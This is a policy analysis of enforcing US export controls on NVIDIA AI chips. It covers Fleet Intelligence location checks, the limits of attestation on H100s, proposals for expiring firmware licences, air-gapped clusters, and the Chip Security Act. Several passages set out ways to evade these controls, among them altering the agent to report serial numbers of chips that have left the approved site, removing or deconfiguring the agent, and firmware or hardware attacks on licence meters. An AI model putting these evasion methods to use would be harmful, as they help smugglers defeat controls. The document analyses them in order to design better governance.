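NVIDIA says it collects serial numbers for inventory, warranty claims and returns. It could also use them to check whether a failed board came from an enrolled server before sending a replacement, or to compare the GPUs it sold to a neocloud with the ones that report. If it had sold 8,192 and only 7,900 reported, the neocloud would have to account for the other 292.

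### Where the location estimate comes from

The agent's list of machine data includes a public network address but no field for location. Operators can use the dashboard to group servers into "compute zones", such as a data center or a country, but they assign those labels themselves, so an auditor shouldn't treat them as measured locations.

The software measures location by timing messages between customers' systems and NVIDIA's servers, according to a Reuters report described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* in December 2025. Its accuracy is comparable to other internet-based location services, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. NVIDIA had not formally confirmed this ability at the time. In its November 2026 announcement, NVIDIA said the tool lets customers verify the location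 of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls.

CSET estimates that timed checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but not always Singapore from the data centers just across the strait in Malaysia.

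How trustworthy the result is depends on the chip's generation. On Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin, the agent collects attestation evidence once a day by default, which shows NVIDIA that a genuine chip is reporting. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper GPUs such as the H100 but does not support attestation on them. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code for customers to inspect, so an H100 owner could alter a copy to report the serial numbers of chips no longer in the approved data center. If the altered agent ran on a server there, the timing would still look right.

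The tool's evidence is weakest for the chips that have been in the field longest. If the example operator were a neocloud outside the United States, NVIDIA would still be relying on the operator's word even if it enrolled all 8,192 of its H100s.

### What happens if an operator removes the agent

NVIDIA's *Usage* describes a single command that deletes the agent's credentials and the addresses it reports to, after which the agent sends no data until someone enrolls it again. Staff can also stop the agent like any other Linux service. The GPU keeps working in either case. NVIDIA suggests the deletion command for retiring a machine, moving to a different reporting server and solving login problems, so a server that stops reporting has not necessarily been moved to China.

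An operator can also keep the agent but configure it to report less. NVIDIA's *Configuration* lists settings that turn off attestation, leave machine information out of the reports, or lengthen the reporting interval from one minute to as much as a day. NVIDIA could make particular settings part of its requirement, but it has not published any such condition.

A gap in the reports is at least visible in the service's data, which it keeps for 365 days by default, although the customer can change that period too. The consequences for the operator depend on whether NVIDIA notices the gap and how it responds.

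### Does the requirement cover chips already installed?

NVIDIA has not said whether the requirement covers chips that companies already own. Its announcement applies the requirement to companies without distinguishing between their old and new chips, so read literally, it covers both. Voltgrid News calls the tool a condition of buying, which is a reasonable guess about how NVIDIA will enforce the requirement. But the same article notes that NVIDIA has not given a start date, a list of covered GPU generations or a consequence for operators that decline.

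NVIDIA's leverage over chips it has already sold depends on whether their owner wants more. It could require a neocloud to enroll its whole fleet before the next delivery, and an expanding neocloud would almost certainly agree. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells NVIDIA systems in Malaysia, told Martin that if promising to implement the tool helps his customers get approved for GPUs, "then, by all means, we're going to do it". A neocloud that had all the GPUs it wanted would have much less reason to agree.

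Press reports suggest that NVIDIA is prepared to use its control over supply. NVIDIA demands customer lists from neoclouds before it allocates GPUs, according to a report by The Information cited in Faisal (2026), *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. NVIDIA declined to comment. It has also reportedly told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Morales (2026), *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. That halt followed a new US licensing rule and was unrelated to refusing Fleet Intelligence, but it suggests that NVIDIA can cut off customers who buy from server makers as well as those who buy direct.

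NVIDIA also says it will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. An inspector can find an empty rack regardless of what the software agent on a nearby server reports, so for H100s the inspections probably matter more than the software.

### How much of the fleet 100,000 GPUs is

In October 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped four million Hopper GPUs and, so far, six million Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA was by then counting the two pieces of silicon in a Blackwell package as separate GPUs, so the Blackwell figure is probably about three million packages. Counting each package as one GPU brings the total to about seven million, and the 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers would be 1.4% of that. The true share is lower, because the total leaves out older generations and the year's worth of chips NVIDIA has shipped since then.

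NVIDIA's cloud service alone has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The tool thus covers fewer chips than may have been smuggled in that one year. The new requirement should raise the number of chips covered, but NVIDIA has not said how many GPUs the non-US neoclouds own.

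### What NVIDIA can do to a refuser without a kill switch

When NVIDIA announced the service, it repeated its denial that its GPUs have kill switches or backdoors, and said that they have no hardware tracking either. If that is right, NVIDIA cannot remotely stop an H100 whose owner has removed the agent, and can only refuse the owner something later, such as support, warranty service or further sales.

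Attestation is a partial exception. NVIDIA runs the service that compares a GPU's signed evidence with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. NVIDIA could presumably make the GPUs of an operator that refuses an update fail. The GPUs would compute as fast as before, but a bank that rents only GPUs that pass the check would rent from someone else. NVIDIA has not threatened to do this, and doing so would make the service less useful as a neutral test of whether somebody has tampered with a chip.

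The statement also describes the chips as they are now, so it would not stop NVIDIA from publishing firmware with a license check next year. But firmware that disables a chip when its license runs out looks a lot like a kill switch, and NVIDIA would find it hard to present it as anything else after telling its customers that kill switches should not exist. A check that only reports a chip's location is easier to reconcile with what NVIDIA has said.

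### Buyers the vendor never meets

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA chips. People who end up with these computers have no partner certificate or order that NVIDIA could cancel, and they can get repairs in Shenzhen.

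Buyers of second-hand GPUs are in a similar position even when they have done nothing wrong. A university that buys 64 used H100s from a bankrupt neocloud may never deal with NVIDIA. Wiping the servers' disks before the sale removes the agent, so the new owner would have to reinstall it. A location check in the VBIOS would remain on the GPUs after the sale.

Refusing to sell a customer future chips also fails if other customers will supply them. The clearest case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that US officials are investigating for diverting chips to China. In June 2025 NVIDIA reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list, but the company kept receiving chips from other NVIDIA customers (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Huang told the senators that he could not be held accountable for whom his customers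 sold to. For its refusal to work, a vendor would have to bind its resellers and server makers to the same list.

### Does the pressure reach only the honest?

Critics can fairly argue that commercial terms work best on companies that were going to comply anyway. A neocloud with a known address, a compliance department and an order for Blackwell servers will install the agent promptly, while a smuggler won't install it at all. Rudometkin supports safeguards against bad actors, but he complained to Martin that customers who had already passed proper screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the new US rules.

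Smuggled chips, however, usually start out as lawful purchases. EconoTimes describes five US cases in which records mention transit points in Southeast Asia and companies that appeared legitimate. To get thousands of GPUs at once, someone has to pose as an honest buyer, and the sales conditions apply to that buyer.

The Megaspeed case supports both the criticism and this reply. McGuire, citing the New York Times, says Megaspeed became a certified NVIDIA cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly incorporated Singapore entity took ownership of it. It had no customers and no experience of running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then raised billions of dollars and spent billions on chips. If certification had depended on signed daily reports from every GPU, Megaspeed would have had to keep the chips where they were supposed to be or explain why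 they had stopped reporting. But in 2023 it would have been buying Hopper GPUs, on which Fleet Intelligence still has no signed reports.

The effect on smuggling depends on how easily smugglers can change routes. Suppose that shell neoclouds supplied 60% of diverted chips and the requirement stopped half of that. Diversion would fall by 30% if smugglers didn't replace the lost chips, but by only 10% if they replaced two-thirds of them through resellers or other kinds of company. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate the real effect. But the requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States, and a smuggler can set up a company that doesn't call itself a neocloud.

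Location reports also don't help against renting. A Chinese company can remotely use GPUs that never leave an approved building in Malaysia, and the agent would report all of those chips as being in the right place. Senator Tim Scott complained of this kind of remote access in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

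The reply seems stronger for new Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, because large buyers need NVIDIA's approval and the GPUs can sign their reports, but the criticism is stronger for H100s already in the field. NVIDIA has little to offer the owners of those H100s except more chips, and the smugglers among them already know how to get chips from other suppliers.

### The risk of driving buyers to rival chips

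A vendor that presses too hard may lose the sale. Fleet Intelligence is free and barely uses the server's processor, so neither its price nor its processor use will drive anyone away, and rewriting software to run on another company's accelerator costs far more. Operators are more likely to object to sharing data, because the agent sends NVIDIA minute-by-minute data on how busy a company's GPUs are, and NVIDIA supplies all of that company's competitors. A government agency in Europe or the Gulf may also dislike sending an inventory of its computing to a California firm that helps customers prepare for US audits.

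NVIDIA's experience in China is an imperfect warning that proposals for chip tracking can hurt sales. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking. NVIDIA had not added any such function. By October, Huang said the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. US export controls and Beijing's wish to build up its own chipmakers probably account for most of that fall, but the tracking debate gave Beijing a reason it could state in public.

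Elsewhere, the alternatives are AMD's accelerators, Google's TPUs and, where governments allow them, Huawei's chips. NVIDIA can impose conditions while demand for its GPUs exceeds supply, because if one neocloud refuses them, another will take its place in the queue. If supply catches up, a rival could advertise that its chips have no tracking. A US law requiring tracking from every American vendor would take that advantage away from AMD and Google, but not from Huawei.

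## Air-gapped clusters and licenses that expire

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence agent has to reach NVIDIA's cloud, and a location check has to reach a timing server, so neither works on an air-gapped cluster. A smuggler might isolate a cluster to block them, but governments also isolate clusters for legitimate reasons. A license that expires could work in both cases, because the chip stops by itself when the license runs out and staff can bring in the next license on a USB drive.

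### Who runs isolated clusters

Defense and intelligence agencies isolate their clusters from outside networks to keep foreign spies from breaking in and classified data from leaking. In June 2026 Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, introduced a system that lets US agencies run NVIDIA's open Nemotron models in air-gapped environments. The agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights, according to *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026).

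Commercial cloud companies also serve classified customers. The neocloud CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos will run CoreWeave's AI cloud in data centers accredited for intelligence work (Constantin, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, 2026). Amazon's cloud business has launched a service for companies that do classified work (Konkel, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*, 2026). A regulator therefore can't sort operators by company, because CoreWeave could run a reporting agent in its public data centers but probably not in its classified ones.

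An air-gapped cluster can still be part of a large network. NVIDIA's *Air-Gapped Installations* defines an air-gapped system as one with no connection to an unsecured network, which would include several sites linked by their own classified network. An agency could put a timing server inside such a network to check where its chips are, but an outside regulator would have to trust the agency's report of the result.

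### What works without a connection

| Task | Does it work offline? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Training and running models | Yes | Staff carry in the data and models |
| Updating the driver and GSP firmware | Yes | From a disk image or a portable copy of NVIDIA's software repositories |
| Updating the VBIOS | Yes | Staff carry in the package and write it through the BMC |
| Installing cluster-management software | Yes | Staff prepare the files on a connected computer |
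| Software licenses | Yes | From a local file or a license server inside the data center |
| Online license checks | No | The server can't reach the vendor |
| Live telemetry | No | The agent can't reach the vendor |
| Delay-based location checks | No | Outside timing messages can't reach the chip |

NVIDIA documents two ways to update the software on an isolated DGX. Staff can download a disk image of the operating system, copy it to removable media and reinstall the server from it. Or they can use a connected computer to copy the software repositories of NVIDIA and of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, onto a portable drive, which can take up to 250 gigabytes. They then plug the drive into the isolated server, set its package manager to read from it, and run an ordinary upgrade. The second method works only within one major version of the DGX operating system, so going from version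 6 to version 7 requires reinstalling.

NVIDIA also supports isolated sites higher up the software stack. Its *Air-Gapped Deployment* explains how to install Run:ai, NVIDIA's software for sharing a cluster among users, without internet access.

An air gap does not technically prevent a cluster from receiving governance firmware, because a new driver includes its GSP firmware whether it arrives over the network or on a drive. Updates will probably arrive later, though, since a secure site has to inspect every drive. Nobody outside the site can see whether staff ever plugged the drive in.

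### The licenses NVIDIA already delivers offline

NVIDIA sells licenses for its virtual GPU software, which lets several virtual machines share one GPU. NVIDIA's guide to its license system describes two ways to supply these licenses without the internet. Staff can install a license file on the virtual machine itself, or run a license server inside the data center and load it by hand with a file of licenses from NVIDIA's web portal. Since version 3.4 of the system, the server's file is valid for three years from the day of download.

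According to NVIDIA's *Licensing*, a virtual machine that starts without a license runs at full capability for 20 minutes before its computing performance drops to an idle level. A machine that had a license but has lost contact with NVIDIA's cloud license server keeps full capability for seven days by default, and a company with its own license server can choose a different period. Full capability returns as soon as the machine obtains a license. NVIDIA's sample output for this licensing feature shows a virtual GPU on an H100.

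NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for version 16, an earlier and ultimately stricter version, says that CUDA programs slowed down after 20 minutes without a license and stopped working after 24 hours. The guide also says that NVIDIA enforces some licenses only by contract. For those products, the status command reports "licensed" even if the machine has obtained no license from a server, so auditors can't use it to tell whether the machine obtained one.

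An operator can avoid these checks by not splitting its GPUs. Rafay, which sells software for running GPU clouds, says ordinary CUDA programs need no license when the driver has the whole GPU, either directly or through a virtual machine. Large training runs use GPUs this way. NVIDIA has a working service for offline licenses, with customers who accept it, but it would not stop an H100 from training a model.

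### Petrie's design for licensing in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposed putting the license check into the accelerator's firmware. Two reports from January 2024 had suggested offline licensing in general terms. Petrie worked out the simplest version that a vendor might deliver as an update, but did not build it.

The design relies on expiry because a regulator can't count on an order to stop reaching the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the order. Blocking a renewal gains the owner nothing, because the license would still expire.

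Each license is a small file containing the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of the chip it is for, and its own ID. The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, an H100 would use that up in a little under seven days.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests counting operations or memory transfers instead of clock cycles. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they roughly measure time in use, which is easy to write a rule around. He only wanted to switch chips on or off, so he didn't need to know what they were computing.

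The chip handles a license as follows:

1. After secure boot, the firmware looks in the chip's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for an unused license.
2. It checks that the license names this chip, that the license ID is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. It permanently records the license ID as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
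4. The chip works normally while the meter counts down with each clock cycle.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute until someone supplies one.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware image, so NVIDIA's signature protects it. An engineer therefore can't replace the key with her own and sign her own licenses.

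For an air-gapped machine, staff collect the chip IDs and send them to the regulator through a web portal or by email. The regulator can ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. It then signs the licenses and passes them to the chip maker for distribution, and staff carry the files to the machine. If each license were one kilobyte, the example operator would carry about eight megabytes for its 8,192 GPUs. The regulator learns nothing from the request about the models on the cluster, but it does learn how many GPUs the site has, which an intelligence agency may regard as secret.

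### Could an H100 support it?

Petrie's design needs three hardware features. Firmware verification blocks modified firmware, rollback protection blocks older genuine firmware that lacks the license check, and secure non-volatile memory records which licenses the chip has used. He estimated that existing chips with these features could support offline licensing within a year, with a proof of concept after about three months and a more robust version after six. He said the development time was hard to estimate because vendors don't publish the details of their chips.

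Petrie thought the H100 probably qualified. NVIDIA's March 2024 product brief for the H100 NVL, a plug-in card version of the chip, describes a security controller with "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". This is more direct evidence of anti-rollback than anything in NVIDIA's DGX manuals, which explain how to force a downgrade. The brief and the manuals are compatible if the card can enforce a minimum firmware version and NVIDIA has not raised that minimum in ordinary releases. But the passage Petrie quotes doesn't specify where the controller stores the minimum, or which firmware it covers beyond the GPU's firmware memory.

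Storing a record of used licenses is the more doubtful part. Ordinary flash memory is a poor choice, because an operator could copy its contents before using a license and restore them afterwards. Petrie suggests spare fuses, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them. With 64 spare fuses and one fuse per license, 90-day licenses would last almost 16 years.

Restarts would make the fuses run out much sooner. In this design, a chip loses the rest of its license when it powers off, so it needs a new one each time it starts. A server that restarted once a month would use up 64 fuses in five years and four months.

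Petrie also describes a version that needs no record of past licenses. At each start, the chip generates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs a license for that request alone. A connected data center could automate this, but staff at an air-gapped one would have to carry requests out and licenses in after every restart.

### The weaknesses Petrie concedes

Petrie accepts that firmware alone can't stop someone who attacks the hardware. An attacker might tamper with the wires that feed the meter, use the chip in a way that avoids the allowance check, or disable the mechanism that halts the chip. Petrie suggests countering meter tampering by comparing several readings and cancelling the rest of the license if they disagree. He offers no specific defense for the halting mechanism, since a defense would depend on how the vendor built it.

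Petrie expects physical attacks to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That seems right for attacks with probes and wires, but a firmware flaw would be much cheaper to exploit, because anyone who learned of it could use it on every chip that still accepted the flawed release. Petrie warns that attackers could keep using a single faulty release indefinitely on chips whose minimum version had not been raised above it. NVIDIA's mining limiter failed in a similar way, because one signed driver lacked the restriction. Petrie thinks licensing would be simpler to build than that limiter, because the chip doesn't have to recognize a type of program, but the vendor would still have to avoid ever releasing a version without the license check.

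### What has followed since 2024

Petrie's later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), moves from firmware to hardware. It proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block checks licenses separately and controls an essential operation, such as addition or data routing. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy less than 1% of a chip the size of the H100. But no update can add circuits to a finished chip, so the example operator's fleet would never have them.

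Other proposals include offline licensing in larger plans. Hendrycks and colleagues want chips to stop working unless they are regularly authorized, though they say firmware measures can only reduce the number of usable smuggled chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) bases an international "pause button" for AI development on expiring licenses, which people could renew by hand for chips with no network connection.

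The engineering has progressed less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and classes on-chip metering as plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it fully, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory accesses, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter that has to resist cheating, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and firmware interfaces give access to them.

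Petrie estimated that a vendor that wanted to develop licensing firmware would need one year. That year ended in 2025, and NVIDIA still lists no licensing firmware for the DGX H100. This doesn't prove the estimate wrong, because NVIDIA may not have wanted to develop it.

### What happens after an operator refuses a renewal

Suppose the example operator did install licensing firmware, and the update raised the minimum version so the operator can't go back to the old firmware. Each of its 8,192 GPUs starts a 90-day license on the same day. Two months later, the regulator offers the next license only if the operator also installs a location check, and the operator refuses.

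| Day | What happens | GPU-hours left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every GPU starts its license | 17.7 million |
| 60 | The operator refuses the condition for renewal | 5.9 million |
| 60 to 90 | The fleet runs at full speed | Falling to zero |
| 90 | Every GPU halts | None |
| After 90 | The GPUs stay halted until the operator obtains new licenses | None |

The operator can use the last 30 days to finish training runs, save its models and move customers to other hardware. It can also negotiate or go to court. Lowering the clock speed would make the licenses last longer, but the GPUs would do about the same total work. GPUs can't share licenses because each license is valid for only one chip.

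From day 90, the operator loses about $393,000 a day in rent at $2 per GPU-hour. Each day's loss is 12 times the rent lost by installing an update once, so few companies would keep refusing for long. The regulator can also repeat the demand at every renewal, about four times a year. An operator that has accepted licensing firmware will therefore find later governance updates very hard to refuse.

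A power cut could end the grace period early. If the electricity failed on day 61, the GPUs would lose the 29 days left on their licenses and would need new ones to compute again. Licensed chips would also be a poor target for thieves, because unplugging a server to move it would erase its licenses.

#### Spare licenses

Operators would want spare licenses to protect against power cuts. If every GPU had one 90-day spare in storage, the operator could keep going until day 180. Petrie calls this "stockpiling" and suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing more. This limits the stockpile, but a cluster needs some spares to survive a restart without outside help.

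Even a 90-day license lasts a long time if the aim is to stop a dangerous training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. If each H100 performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, the example fleet would pass that threshold in 35 days. The 30 days left after the refusal would not quite be enough to train such a model from scratch, but with a spare license for each GPU, the operator could train three. To stop training in an emergency, a regulator would need licenses that last a week or two and very few spares.

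### Getting the first licensing firmware onto a chip

Expiry affects only chips that already run the licensing firmware. An H100 from 2024 has no meter and does not check for a license, so nothing happens to it on day 90. The first installation therefore faces the same difficulties as any other update, and probably more resistance, because an operator that foresees the timeline above knows that accepting one update would commit it to accepting others.

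The vendor also has to raise the minimum version at that first installation. Otherwise the operator could wait for its license to run out and reinstall the old GPU firmware. Petrie recommends checking afterwards that the minimum has gone up.

| When the chip gets the firmware | Chips it covers | Chips it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At the factory, before export | New chips | Everything already sold |
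| During repair or replacement | Boards that go back to the vendor | Working boards, and those that independent shops repair |
| As a condition of buying more chips | The fleets of growing companies | Fleets of companies that aren't buying or that buy through others |
| As a condition of a new export license | Chips that cross a border lawfully | Chips already abroad, and smuggled ones |

Factory installation is the easiest method because the vendor can set the higher minimum firmware version before anybody else touches the chip. However, it only covers new chips, so the licensed share of a fleet grows slowly. If the example operator doubled its fleet with licensed chips and kept the old ones, half of its GPUs would still run without a license.

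Updating firmware through repairs is even slower. If 5% of accelerators are replaced each year, most of the fleet would still run old firmware after five years. Petrie suggests also making the firmware a condition of the warranty, which would speed up adoption among owners who care about the warranty.

Export rules could offer a larger incentive. In 2025, Burga proposed limiting companies in some countries to importing 200 H100-equivalent chips a year without a full export license, or 1,700 if the chips had approved security features, which could include offline licensing. He valued 1,700 chips at $42.5 million, so a company could import another $37.5 million worth each year if its chips had the features. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule Burga wanted to amend, but a government could attach the same incentive to another rule.

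Burga's incentive applies to the new chips. To cover old chips, the government would have to let a company import 1,700 new ones only if its existing fleet also ran the licensing firmware. In Petrie's version, owners must update their chips to keep a favorable status for future export approvals. This is probably the most effective of the four routes for a growing company, since it could put the licensing firmware on all 8,192 of the example operator's GPUs at once.

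These routes do little about chips that smugglers already hold, but licensing firmware on lawful fleets would make those fleets a less useful source of additional chips for them.

### Outages

The most practical objection to expiring licenses is that a clerical or technical failure could stop thousands of healthy GPUs. The cause can be minor. According to NVIDIA's notes for version 19 of its virtual GPU software, which already uses licenses, a machine can't obtain one if its clock differs from the license server's by more than 10 minutes. A common cause is that one of the two failed to adjust for daylight saving time. Petrie's 2024 design would avoid this particular fault because the chip counts cycles and doesn't use the date.

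The usual solution is to give operators extra time and backup ways to get a license. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licenses that last for days, so that staff have time to restore a broken connection, and emergency delivery by satellite or on a storage device. NVIDIA lets companies run up to nine license servers in a group, so that another takes over if one fails. These measures should be enough for connected operators most of the time. But every extra day that a chip can run through an outage is also a day that it can run after a refusal, which weakens the regulator's control.

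Isolated clusters fare worse, particularly under the 2025 hardware design, in which each security block starts with no allowance at power-on and needs a license for a new 128-bit random number. With 1,000 blocks per chip, restarting 8,192 GPUs would generate about 131 megabytes of random numbers, which staff would have to carry out of the building before the cluster could compute again. Security officers at an intelligence agency would have good reason to object, because encrypted secrets also look like random numbers.

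A government could avoid this by keeping a signing device inside its own secure network, much as NVIDIA's customers run license servers inside their data centers. Asking the vendor for firmware without the license check would be a mistake, because that signed release could leak and run on anyone's chips. Long-lasting licenses tied to the IDs of the government's own chips would be safer, because no one else could use them.

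### Who holds the signing key

If a single regulator signs all the licenses, one stolen key lets the thief license every chip for as long as the chips trust that key. If the key is lost, no chip can get a new license. In 2025, Petrie proposed keeping backups in several places, storing keys in dedicated hardware, and using separate keys for different batches of chips.

He also suggests requiring signatures from several parties. If a license needs signatures from any *k* of *n* regulators, a thief has to steal *k* keys, and *n* − *k* + 1 regulators have to refuse before an operator is cut off. If two of three regulators must sign, a thief needs two keys, and two regulators have to refuse to cut an operator off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions licenses from any one of a set of governments. With three governments in the set, all three would have to refuse before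 an operator lost the use of its chips, but a thief would need only one key.

For chips already sold, the vendor remains a single point of failure no matter what regulators arrange. The regulator's public key is in the firmware, so NVIDIA could sign a new release that replaces a lost or stolen key, or one that has no license check. The 2025 design removes this power by wiring the public keys permanently into the chip, but then nobody could replace them after a disaster.

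### Abuse by the issuer

The proposals are least convincing on the risk of abuse. Whoever issues licenses could withhold them to punish a critic, favor a competitor or pressure another country. A Malaysian neocloud that needed a new license from Washington every 90 days would be taking a risk that it doesn't take with an ordinary H100, and Huawei would surely use that risk as a selling point for its own chips.

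Petrie argues that chip makers should probably not decide who gets licenses, because they have their own interests, such as avoiding bad publicity from a refusal. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, describe authorization from "the compute provider". Petrie left the choice of regulator open in 2024, and his 2025 paper excludes the question of how to make authorization decisions. That is fair for an engineering proposal, but an operator would want to know who will make those decisions, and how, before deciding whether to install the firmware.

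Some technical limits on what happens when a license expires would help. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips could allow a basic set of safe actions even without a license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* allows for reduced capacity after expiry instead of a shutdown. A hospital whose license lapsed might then be able to keep reading scans, though someone would have to define the safe actions in advance, and a hospital's model can't easily be distinguished from anyone else's at the chip level.

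If a chip stopped only when several independent governments refused it a license, operators would be better protected, but it would also be harder to withhold a license from a real offender. Whatever the design, an operator would need written reasons for a refusal and a license that stays in force until an appeal is over. Cryptography can't provide either of these, and a court case would rarely finish within 90 days.

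## What law can require of chips already sold

Expiring licenses work only on chips that already run licensing firmware, and sales terms bind only customers who want something more from the vendor. A law could reach everyone else by requiring operators to install the update. The Chip Security Act is the closest the United States has come to such a law, but its latest available text would not require an operator to update an H100 whose location, user and use stay the same. It would impose a duty when the chip crossed a border or changed hands abroad, and regular inspections might satisfy that duty without new firmware.

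### From a 2025 bill to the defense bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the first version of the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a House version on March 26, 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Representative Bill Huizenga then offered a revised text as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. That text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), dates from June 28 and appears to be the latest full public version.

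The House passed its defense bill by 219 votes to 206 on July 22, according to MeriTalk, apparently without the chip amendment. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists a Huizenga floor amendment on missile technology instead. A package of changes to the Senate's defense bill was to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report on Senator Jim Banks' website. But the Senate's bill stalled.

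The chip bills came up again in the year-end negotiations between the House and Senate over the defense bill. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for them for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills and that Scott's was the last approval needed, and cites a Bloomberg report that the text could appear within days. As of December 5, the Chip Security Act looks likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but its final wording may differ from the June text.

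### What triggers a duty

Under the June text, the Secretary of Commerce must require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip that "is exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred" to or within a foreign country. The mechanism must reliably show whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another that the Secretary names. The H100 is covered because the amendment applies to data-center chips in its export-control category.

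The three triggers have the same meanings as in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export takes the chip out of the United States, and a re-export takes it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, so it can happen even if nobody moves the chip.

| What happens to an H100 | Trigger | Must it have a mechanism? |
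|---|---|---|
| It stays in Virginia with the same operator | None | No |
| A US operator sells it to another US company, which keeps it in the country | None | No |
| It stays in Malaysia with the same operator and use | None | No, on the most natural reading |
| A Malaysian operator sells it to a neighbor in the same building | In-country transfer | Yes |
| Its operator moves it from Malaysia to Indonesia | Re-export | Yes |
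| A US operator ships it to its own data center in Malaysia | Export | Yes |
| A customer in another country rents it over the internet | Probably none | Probably not |
| It fails in Malaysia, and the vendor ships a new board from abroad | Export or re-export of the new board | Only the new board |

The two American rows don't depend on interpretation, because the amendment states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to apply its requirements to chips in the United States. If the example operator's 8,192 H100s are in Virginia, the Act would give the operator no reason to install anything until it wanted to send some abroad.

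The third row is less certain. A government lawyer could argue that a chip "that is exported" means any chip of the exported kind, including one that reached Malaysia in 2024. But the June text uses "has been exported" for chips already abroad, where it lets the Secretary verify their ownership and location, and the paragraph on mechanisms doesn't use that phrase. US courts also tend to read the present tense in a statute as excluding the past. In *Carr v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a criminal law about a person who "travels" between states did not cover journeys made before the law took effect.

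The amendment is even clearer about later, stronger mechanisms, which the Secretary may require "at the time the product is exported", re-exported or transferred. A chip exported from the United States in 2028 with a first-generation location check would therefore not need the improved 2030 version unless it was later re-exported or transferred.

An operator with a stationary chip abroad might still have to deal with the Commerce Department, because the Secretary could keep a record of each chip's location and current user and verify it in any suitable way. This power to locate chips does not require anyone to change their firmware. A US official who wanted to inspect a data center in Malaysia would also need Malaysia's cooperation.

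The Act could discourage the resale of old accelerators, because selling a used chip triggers its requirements while keeping the chip does not. An owner might also sell the company that holds the chips instead, then argue that the end user had not changed. Commerce should address that case in its rule, since smugglers already commonly use shell companies.

### Who would have to act

The June text specifies which chips need a mechanism but not who must provide it. It leaves "the categories of persons subject to this requirement" to the Commerce Department's rulemaking. The only companies it clearly excludes are manufacturers that don't design the chip, such as TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's chips in Taiwan.

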